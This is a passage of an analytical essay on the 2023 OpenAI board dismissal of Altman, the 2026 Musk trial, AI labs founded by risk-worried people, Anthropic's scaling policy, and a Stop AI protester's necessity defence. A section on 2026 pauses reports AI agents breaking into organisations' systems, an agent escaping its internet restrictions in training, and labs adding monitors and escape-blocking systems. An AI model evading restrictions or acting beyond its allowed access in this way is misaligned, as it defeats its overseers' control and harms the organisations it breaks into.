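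Other witnesses at the 2026 trial described similar behaviour. McCauley said in a recorded deposition that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that others at the company were copying Altman's dishonesty. Sutskever said he had spent about a year collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", which he set out for the board in a 52-page document. Murati was concerned that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

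Altman rejected this description, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Musk's lawyer began his cross-examination of Altman by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?", and pressed him about the directors' accusations of dishonesty (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). The jury had to decide whether Altman and OpenAI had betrayed the charity's founding purpose, so its verdict could not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss him.

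The law firm WilmerHale had already investigated, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, and that their statement of 17 November had given their reasons accurately. It found that they had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

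This review has limits. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI kept the full report private, and the summary didn't explain what had destroyed the trust, as Gerut (2024) notes in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*. The company also had a motive to deny that the board had dismissed Altman over safety.

The former directors also had a motive to deny that fear of AI led them to dismiss Altman, since by then it had become an embarrassing explanation. But they had complained about his candour on the first day, before anybody blamed effective altruism. Toner and the company disagree about nearly everything else, which makes their shared denial more credible. Even so, Fortune (2025) still wrote a year and a half later that the directors had worried about Altman's communication "particularly regarding AI safety".

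### "Consistent with the mission"

During the crisis, Toner said that the company's collapse would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. This remark did more than any other to make the directors look like fanatics. Employees repeated it as proof that she would rather destroy their work than lose an argument.

She later said that she was responding to "intimidation tactics" by one of OpenAI's lawyers. Her point was that the charity's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that the for-profit arm was only a means to this. If the trustees of a cancer charity found they couldn't trust the person running its fundraising shops, they could close the shops without giving up on cancer patients. In the same way, a board that had to keep OpenAI's business alive whatever happened would be serving the business instead of the mission.

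This describes the directors' duties correctly, but it was a poor guide to what they should do that weekend. The for-profit arm did nearly all the work, and without it the charity would have had little means of pursuing its mission. The work would also have continued elsewhere, because most of the staff were ready to go to Microsoft, where they could have built the same systems with no charity in control. If the directors thought advanced AI needed a board that put humanity before profit, that would have been close to the worst possible result.

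### How much the belief mattered

Trust and safety are harder to separate than Toner's explanation or WilmerHale's finding suggests. Some of the false information Toner complained of was about safety. If a chief executive misreports which safety checks his company has carried out, his directors have reason to distrust him, and they also can't tell whether the product is safe. This is compatible with WilmerHale's finding, because the directors could have had this concern without thinking that any particular product was dangerous.

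Several directors also linked Altman's conduct to the technology's future. McCauley worried that the board was losing control just as "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever testified that Altman's behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. On the Sunday night, Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and did not want his "hand on agi". That was her own hurried summary, written to the man they had dismissed, but it fits what McCauley and Sutskever later said under oath.

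Murati's own complaints, by contrast, were "completely management related" and did not depend on believing that AI could be catastrophic. In a 2022 document that she apparently shared with Altman, she objected to constant panic, shifting priorities and his goal of reaching $100 million in revenue by any means.

Many boards that had never heard of existential risk would consider dismissing a chief executive who repeatedly misled them. The belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic probably had more influence on what the directors did after the dismissal. A board that saw OpenAI as an ordinary software company would have found it much harder to hold out for days while nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The critics were therefore right that concern about AI shaped the directors' sense of duty, but wrong to infer that it was the reason they dismissed Altman.

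The critics also used the affair to discredit the belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Even if fear of AI had been the directors' only motive, their failure would show that they handled the dismissal badly, but it would not be evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

### Authority and grounds

Few people dispute that the directors were entitled to dismiss Altman. WilmerHale found that they had acted within their "broad discretion". Altman himself has conceded the point. Under questioning from his own side's lawyer, he added that the same board had legally rehired him and appointed its successors.

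The directors' reasons are harder to assess. WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which is a weaker criticism of the board than it sounds, because a board may have good reason to dismiss someone it could also have kept. Taylor told reporters that the review found that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

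Toner said that Altman was the board's main source of information about the company. That makes misleading the board a serious offence even if no harm follows, because directors who can't trust what they are told can't detect harm. Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and falsely told people it didn't need one. Schizer replied that no board could accept this, even if the model turned out to be perfectly safe. He judged the conduct by the risk it created, as Clifford judged his shipowner.

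The witnesses against Altman were not all independent of one another. According to Field, some accounts say Murati supplied Sutskever with much of his material, including screenshots and allegations about Altman's time at his previous company. The board therefore could not count Sutskever's document and Murati's complaints as two separate sources. The directors also had some evidence of their own, because they knew what Altman had failed to tell them and could compare what he had said to each of them about Toner.

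The board did not give Altman a chance to answer. He might have had a good explanation for some of the incidents, and a board that accuses its chief executive of lying has a particular duty to find out. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the directors meant well but that the problems weren't serious enough to justify dismissal. The board could have tried a formal reprimand or an outside inquiry. Toner replies that the directors had been trying to improve the flow of information for some time, and that the executives who came to them in October saw no prospect of Altman changing.

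The directors also had reason to act soon, because they had exactly the four votes they needed. If Altman had replaced Toner with an ally, the other three could not have dismissed him by themselves.

Dismissing Altman was a reasonable decision if the testimony is broadly accurate, though other reasonable directors might have investigated first. No court has tested the most serious claims one by one, and the decision looks much worse if those claims are false.

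### A plan that ended with the announcement

WilmerHale found that the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners and without expecting to destabilise the company. Yet Toner has said they kept their plan secret because they were sure Altman would fight back if he found out. So they expected him to resist, but planned only for what he might do before the announcement. This criticism rests on what they already believed on 16 November, so it doesn't depend on outcome bias.

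The secrecy explains why the directors consulted so few people. An early report cited by Semafor claimed they hadn't even sought legal advice, though Toner says they had a legal team. But they also had little to say once the news was out, which secrecy does not explain. They could have written a detailed account for the staff in advance and released it with the announcement, at little extra risk of a leak. Instead, employees had one vague phrase to weigh against Altman's version. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup".

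Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, couldn't get a clear answer from the directors either. "It was amateur city, as far as I was concerned," he testified, according to Courthouse News. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Nadella strongly supported Altman, so he was not neutral. Still, the directors needed him more than they needed anyone else outside the company, and they failed to give him a reason to stay out of the dispute.

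The directors had even less success with Murati, whose complaints had helped persuade them to dismiss Altman. She told them she would remain interim chief executive only if they could make the decision look legitimate. Toner thought Murati could do that best herself, by telling her team what she had told the board. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner testified, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Toner has a point, but the directors should have found out whether Murati would defend the decision before they put her in charge. They had another reason to get her agreement first, because a fuller explanation would probably have exposed her as a source.

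An example with invented numbers illustrates how much haste may have reduced the board's chance of success. Suppose the directors thought a lasting dismissal would do as much good as a failed one would do harm. They should then have acted only if the chance of success was above 50%. Suppose that chance was 30% if they acted at once, or 80% if they first spent two weeks winning over Murati and Microsoft without Altman finding out. If the risk of a leak that would ruin the plan was 30%, preparing first would have given them a 56% chance of success (0.7 × 0.8). Preparing would have been better than acting at once unless the risk of a leak was above 62.5%, since 0.375 × 0.8 is 30%. Toner's account suggests that a leak was not inevitable, because the directors had already discussed Altman's removal for weeks without him hearing of it.

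Good grounds for dismissing Altman would not justify an attempt that had no realistic chance of success. Even a director who was certain that he had lied should have voted against dismissing him on 17 November if she expected the attempt to fail and leave him stronger.

### Whether the attempt weakened oversight

The dismissal turned out badly by the directors' own aims. They lost their seats, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors didn't have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In 2024 the company dissolved her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control.

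The attempt to dismiss Altman may also have made the threat of dismissal useless. In June 2023 he had told an interviewer that it was important that the board could fire him. As long as everyone believed it could, he had a reason to keep the directors satisfied, even if they never used that power. After November, any director who considered challenging him had to expect the staff and Microsoft to take his side. Toby Ord remarked that the board had turned out to be unable to fire him.

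It's less clear how much power the directors lost. Microsoft could have hired OpenAI's willing staff at any time, and many of them held shares they would soon be able to sell, so they had a lot to lose if the company collapsed. These pressures existed before the dismissal. Schizer's criticisms also suggest that the board was weak before it challenged Altman. He argued that the non-profit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return, both in the 2025 restructuring and in Microsoft's $10 billion investment of early 2023, when Toner and McCauley were still directors. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the non-profit's stake is now worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it couldn't afford.

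On this view, the directors helped outsiders by showing them they couldn't rely on such boards. Jaan Tallinn, who has given millions to causes linked to effective altruism, told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". Altman made a similar point in a podcast remark that came up at the trial. He said the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure", according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*.

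But a single failure doesn't show that the board could never have succeeded. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, attributes the outcome to the directors' failure to persuade executives and employees. If Murati had defended the decision on the first day, far fewer of her colleagues might have signed the letter. The pressures on the board already existed, but the directors' poor preparation let them take full effect.

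The clearest loss was that directors willing to say no to Altman left the board. If they had not dismissed him, they might still have been there when OpenAI restructured in 2025. But if Toner is right that he was already trying to remove her, they might have lost their majority anyway, without ever having used it.

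## Did people who feared advanced AI make it more dangerous by building it?

OpenAI's directors were trying to control a company that existed largely because its founders were afraid of AI. Anthropic began the same way, and DeepMind found an early investor through a conference that Yudkowsky had helped start. Critics accuse the people who feared AI of starting the race they were afraid of. The founders answer that somebody would have built advanced AI anyway, and that it matters who does it.

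### From worry to laboratories

In 2001 Yudkowsky set up a mailing list whose topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when an AI begins to redesign itself and quickly becomes superintelligent. He still hoped for superintelligence then, and came to fear it later. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, wrote on the list. In 2006 Yudkowsky, the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the promise and dangers of such machines. Legg and Demis Hassabis both spoke there in 2010. Afterwards Hassabis went to Thiel's house and asked him to back DeepMind, which aimed to build AGI, and Thiel invested $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, who had learned to fear AI from Yudkowsky's writing, invested in it the following year.

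Émile Torres tells this story in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* to support the charge that nobody has done more to speed up the race to AGI than the people who say it could kill everyone. Altman made a similar point in 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He was partly teasing Yudkowsky, but he was in a good position to know how OpenAI began.

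Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Musk worried about what Google would do with it. Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page of Google called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later Altman proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and make safety "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman and Musk, would govern it.

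Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led a $124 million funding round for it. Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018 after a struggle over who would run it, signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. At the 2026 trial, the judge told the lawyers that Musk was himself building a company "in the exact same space" despite the dangers he saw in AI, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Musk's fears grew whenever someone else was in charge, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports.

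Torres is therefore right that fear of AI helped to create several of the companies now competing to build it. But the history doesn't support Torres's further claim that there would probably be no race without the believers. Hinton and his students showed in 2012 how well large neural networks could recognise images, and researchers at Google published the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals in 2017. Neither advance depended on anyone's fear of extinction. Microsoft's $13 billion was also far more than the believers gave OpenAI. But large investors usually arrive once something works, so a little money in 2010 may have mattered more than a great deal ten years later. The believers probably brought the race forward, though nobody can say by how much.

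Torres also treats the believers as one group. Yudkowsky has never run a frontier laboratory and wants governments to shut down all such laboratories, while Amodei runs one and thinks a halt would be a mistake. The charge of inconsistency fits Tallinn better, since he has supported both the campaign for a pause and a company it would have applied to.

### A board seat for $30 million

Some believers tried to influence laboratories that already existed. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) explains that its director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy justified the grant more by this partnership than by the research the money would fund. In what now looks like a good forecast, it thought that if AI transformed the world within 20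 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

The grant page also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both then worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the laboratories to build relationships with. The advice may have been good, but two of the advisers worked for the grant's recipient.

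Critics and defenders disagree about whether the grant sped up AI. OpenAI was more than a year old and had other donors when it received the grant. According to Fortune (2024), it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others as a non-profit, so the grant was about a fifth of the total. Defenders think that OpenAI would otherwise have turned to investors sooner, in which case the grant may even have slowed it down. Critics reply that this kind of research is a gamble, and that more money pays for more attempts.

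Suppose, using invented odds, that each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing the breakthrough that attracts large investors. OpenAI would have a 65% chance of at least one breakthrough with $105 million (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁵) and a 74% chance with $135 million. On these figures, the $30 million grant mattered, but only if OpenAI couldn't have found the same amount elsewhere. Karnofsky accepts that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare.

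Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI mainly gained an endorsement from Open Philanthropy's grant. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy was known for worrying about AI, so its support gave a laboratory building AI a credibility that the same amount from another donor could not have.

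Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, but outsiders still can't tell. Some defenders say it led to improvements that no one can describe because of confidentiality, so critics can't check the claim. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined it that year. If the lasting benefit of the grant was to keep people who worried about AI on OpenAI's board, most of that benefit disappeared when the attempt to dismiss Altman failed.

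### The founders' argument

The founders start from the premise in Altman's email that somebody will build advanced AI whatever any one person decides. This is plausible, because many companies and governments want it. But the date still matters because it determines how long people have to prepare, just as a town that expects a flood is better off with ten years to build a wall than with two. So even if AGI was inevitable, a founder is still responsible for making it arrive sooner, if he did.

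The founders also argue that if AI is coming anyway, careful people should be the ones to build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the danger depends on how developers train their systems, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they will hold a system back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

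Amodei also expects a careful company to improve its rivals, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this trick but suspects that some candidates just praise whatever they think Anthropic wants them to praise.

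Anyone who trusts himself more than his rivals can use the same argument. In 2017, two years after founding a laboratory with Musk because they didn't trust Google, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to him that they shared his fear that Hassabis would use AGI to make himself a dictator. They added that this fear was also a reason not to give Musk enough control to become one. If four founders each start a laboratory because they think theirs will be the most careful, at least three of them are mistaken, and all four laboratories compete with one another.

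The founders' remaining premise is that safety researchers need to study the most capable models. Amodei (2026) defends it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Slowing down to study them, he says, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about how AI goes wrong.

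If Amodei is right, an extra year is worth much more now than in 2023, so the founders lost little by hurrying through the early stages. But governments needed those years too, since they take a long time to write laws and train inspectors. The hurry also left several very rich companies competing when Amodei wants them all to slow down.

Researchers who need the best models don't necessarily need to own the company that makes them. Amodei now wants every frontier laboratory to let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. If that works, outsiders can do at least some of the research that was supposed to require founding a laboratory. The founders can reply that no company would have let evaluators in unless a competitor had done so first.

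### What the bet is worth

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% if existing companies stay in the lead, and 15% if a new, more careful laboratory takes it. The new laboratory has a 30% chance of leading. Leaving aside the effect of extra competition, founding it lowers the risk to

0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 20% = 18.5%.

The gain is a 1.5 percentage point reduction in risk, or 120 million lives in expectation if the catastrophe would kill everyone. But a new competitor also pressures all the others to move faster and test less. If this raises the risk by 1.5 points, it cancels the gain. If it raises the risk by 3 points, the founders have increased the overall risk by as much as they hoped to reduce it.

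The answer depends heavily on guesses about which reasonable people could differ.

| Chance that the careful laboratory leads | Cut in risk if it leads | Extra risk from competition that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| 30% | 5 points | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 5 points |

A successful Race to the Top would improve these figures, because the laboratory would then do some good even when a rival leads. If its example lowers the risk by one point in those cases, the gain in the middle row rises from 1.5 to 2.2 points (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1).

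The chance of leading is the easiest figure to judge in hindsight. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI are now so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up. If that is right, 30% would not have been a wild overestimate. But the company leading in 2026 may no longer lead when AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe.

Nobody can measure the other two figures. To find out how much a careful leader lowers the risk, researchers would need to compare superintelligent systems built by careful and careless companies, and no such systems exist. To find out how much risk the extra competition adds, they would need to know how fast Google and the others would have moved without OpenAI and Anthropic. Some critics within effective altruism are sure that both companies shortened the time available by more than any later safety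 work could make up for, but they can't check this any better than the founders can check the opposite.

An episode from 2022 offers some evidence. Anthropic had a chatbot ready that summer but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the rush began anyway. Anthropic's defenders say this confirms that others will go ahead whatever one company does. Its critics point out that people who feared AI had also founded OpenAI, the company that went ahead.

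When the evidence leaves so much room for guesswork, the interests of the people guessing matter more. Anthropic's founders may have guessed correctly, but acting on the guess made them billionaires, so they had even more reason than their employees to find the argument convincing. They also guessed on behalf of people who would share the danger but had no say in the decision.

### The promise to pause

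Since nobody can check the estimates, it is more useful to ask whether the careful laboratory stays careful when that means giving something up. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

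Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one company paused and the rest did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that a board member wrote that the company should respond more flexibly instead of binding itself in advance.

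The board member's comparison to Odysseus counts against his own argument. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew that once he heard the Sirens, he would want to steer towards them. A promise to pause is useful for the same reason, since there will always be a good argument for carrying on when the time comes. Competitors were an obvious part of that argument in 2023. Either Anthropic should not have made the promise, or it gave in to the kind of pressure that the promise was meant to guard against.

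Anthropic's defenders can reasonably answer that in 2023 the company could still hope its rivals and governments would bind themselves in the same way, and that by 2026 they clearly had not. Anthropic also announced the change openly, and the new version of its policy has rules for publishing risk reports and letting outside reviewers examine them. The original policy also influenced others. GovAI credits frameworks of this kind with laying a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, which is some of the best evidence that a Race to the Top can happen.

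Still, the change weakens the founders' case, because a careful laboratory offers less protection if it relaxes its rules whenever its rivals press on. If the laboratory's lead would cut the risk from 20% to 18% instead of 15%, the gain in the earlier example falls from 1.5 points to 0.6. Outsiders also have less reason to rely on its other promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had gone through nine versions by July 2026. Frequent revision is sensible in such a fast-changing field, but a company that can rewrite its own rules is not bound by them as it would be by a law.

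### Pauses after the break-ins

In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's position that democratic governments must set the rules. Anthropic didn't offer to pause by itself. According to Quartz (2026), it argued that pausing alone would only change who was in the lead, and that a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in different countries to stop together and check on one another. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who has written two books about algorithms, doubted that Anthropic meant it. He told Scientific American that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

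Within three months, both companies had paused some of their work after their AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it postponed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got round the restrictions on its internet access during training, and the company paused a much wider range of work on its most capable models. It also reportedly shelved a model planned for release in October.

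They also made other changes. OpenAI installed monitoring that should alert its staff within 30 minutes to worrying behaviour by a model, and pause the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. That is roughly 3% of its staff, which is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race but not a major change to the company.

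No law required any of this, and Anthropic had dropped the pledge that might once have obliged it to pause. People who expected the companies to ignore every warning were wrong. But the pauses came after the harm and covered only part of the companies' work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) stresses that neither company was stopping work altogether. An ordinary chemical company would also close a leaking plant, so the pauses are not proof that the founders went into AI to keep people safe.

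### Amodei asks everyone to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind about speed because AI was getting better at building its own successors and progress had become drastically faster since the summer. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar aims could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

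He proposed that frontier companies admit outside evaluators, that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that they then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He said that limiting the pace did not mean halting training. Of these steps, Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, who had begun work by November.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Hassabis also expressed support. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could hold back what they had developed. Trump rejected a slowdown. According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

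This response is good evidence for the founders' claim that leading gives them influence. The 2023 letter did not get any laboratory to pause, but after Amodei published one essay, his main competitor made a specific promise. Outside the industry, he would have been one more worried scientist. However, OpenAI may already have been willing to act. Altman said that people there had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, and the attack on Hugging Face had given them good reason to. Admitting evaluators also demands far less of a company than slowing down, which neither man offered to do unless others did too.

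Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to be responsible, and that its example encourages other companies to do both. Since he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, he thinks the gain in responsibility doesn't make up for the faster race. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and writes that a company in second place can still lead others to improve, though less strongly. The danger he describes includes Anthropic's own work, since he says that AI has begun to help build its successors there as well as elsewhere.

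The suspicion that he was advertising is harder to assess, since he could be sincere about the danger and still prefer a remedy that suits his company. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared. Asking for limits on its own growth would be unlikely to impress investors, but limits on every company would help whichever was already ahead. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordination is that companies would not have to give up their commercial position.

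Amodei also writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends on the beliefs of Anthropic's leaders, who have not said what evidence would change their minds. The old policy at least tied a pause to particular levels of capability.

A more convincing test would be whether Anthropic gives up something valuable before an accident, while its rivals carry on. Amodei says the company has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, but says it doesn't always. The clearest example is still its decision to hold back a chatbot in 2022, but it had no paying customers at the time.

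## Does the law excuse protesters who believe AI could end humanity?

Activists lack the power that heads of frontier laboratories have to slow AI development, and some have tried to block access to the laboratories' offices instead. Members of Stop AI, a small group formed in Oakland, California, in 2024, have repeatedly blockaded OpenAI's offices. The group wants a permanent international ban on developing AI that rivals or exceeds people. In 2026 one of its organisers, Wynd Kaufmyn, asked a San Francisco jury to excuse her because she had been trying to prevent human extinction, but the jury convicted her.

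### The blockade and the trial

Kaufmyn taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. On 22 February 2025, she and other members of Stop AI went to OpenAI's headquarters, which was closed for the weekend. Guido Reichstadter, who went on hunger strike outside Anthropic later that year, locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door. KQED reports that he claimed a "right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action to stop an imminent threat".

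The protesters then sat down in front of the door, and OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, officers told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at the scene of a riot. She and her co-defendants, Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, who has since disappeared, admitted blocking the doors. They wanted a trial because it would draw attention to their cause. Their defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, but a judge threw it out.

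Kaufmyn was the first of them to stand trial. Stuart Russell, a UC Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, testified for her. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that she pleaded not guilty, arguing that her actions were necessary, and that the jury convicted her in June 2026.

Judge Michael Begert later dismissed the business-interference count "because of first amendment issues", according to Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, plus fines that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan said they would challenge that order. News reports mention no appeal against the three remaining convictions. Kaufmyn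 went to jail on 14 August.

### What she had to prove

The necessity defence excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater and imminent harm when no lawful alternative existed. Suppose a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin to keep warm. She has damaged someone's property, but few people would want a court to punish her.

In California, judges explain the defence to jurors using an official text, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025). The defendant must prove that:

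1. she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
2. she had no adequate legal alternative;
3. her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided;
4. she actually believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm;
5. a reasonable person would also have believed this in the circumstances;
6. she did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

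She has to show that each of these is more likely than not, but she doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is. A hiker with a one in five chance of freezing to death is in serious danger, even though she would probably survive the night. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% could therefore still use the defence, if she could prove everything else.

David Krueger said afterwards that the jury had rejected Kaufmyn's necessity defence, according to NDTV, which suggests that the judge let the jurors consider it. The defence fails if the defendant doesn't prove any one of the six requirements. Jurors don't have to explain a verdict, so nobody outside the jury can say which requirement decided the case.

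### An emergency with no lawful way out

Kaufmyn believed there was a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years". Even if she was right, it's hard to call that an emergency in the legal sense. A hiker who breaks into a cabin in October because she expects blizzards by January has no defence, since she has time to find somewhere else to stay.

Weeks before Kaufmyn's conviction, California's Court of Appeal took a strict view of what counts as an emergency in *People v. Hsiung* (2026), reproduced by the Animal Legal & Historical Center. Wayne Hsiung had organised animal rights activists who entered a poultry farm and took birds they thought were suffering. Beforehand, he obtained legal opinions, consulted a vet and helped prepare the volunteers. The judges held that people who plan so far ahead are not responding to an emergency, so Hsiung could not use the defence.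 Stop AI had also planned its protest, one of a series that began in October 2024.

This reasoning awkwardly favours a protester who acts on impulse over one who takes time to make sure nobody gets hurt. Believers can also object that the last chance to prevent a disaster may come long before the disaster itself. If a ship will hit an iceberg in an hour but can avoid it only by turning in the next five minutes, the crew already faces an emergency. The Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that many American states have borrowed from, does not require imminence, only that the act was necessary. But Kaufmyn would still have struggled under that rule, because nothing suggests that 22 February was humanity's last chance, and she could have made the same protest a week later.

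She would also have struggled to claim that she had no legal alternative, because she could have protested on the pavement as offered, lobbied politicians or campaigned for a new law. In 1985 a California court refused the defence to people who had trespassed at a plant that made nuclear missiles, because they hadn't shown that they lacked such alternatives. Few people doubt that nuclear weapons could kill millions, so the defence can fail even when the feared harm isn't speculative.

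Kaufmyn could reply that a legal alternative is adequate only if it has some chance of working in time. She had a better argument than Hsiung, who could have obliged a magistrate to order a search of the farm by making a sworn complaint. No similar procedure would have made officials inspect OpenAI for extinction risk. However, courts usually treat ordinary politics as an adequate alternative even when it is slow and likely to fail. Kaufmyn's own plans don't help her argument either. She told Gazetteer SF that Stop AI was turning to City Hall because legislators were the ones who needed to stop the companies.

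Chaining the doors of a closed office also did nothing directly to stop anyone building AI, so its value lay in publicity. If the publicity lowered the risk of extinction by just one in a billion, it saved eight lives in expectation, and a consequentialist might think this easily worth a broken chain and an hour of police time. But supporters of almost any cause could produce a similar calculation. In 1991 a federal appeals court heard the case of protesters who had disrupted a tax office over American policy in El Salvador, and ruled that necessity can never excuse breaking one law to protest against something else. That ruling doesn't bind California's state courts, but it shows how little weight judges give to benefits that depend on persuading other people.

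### A sincere belief, and a reasonable one

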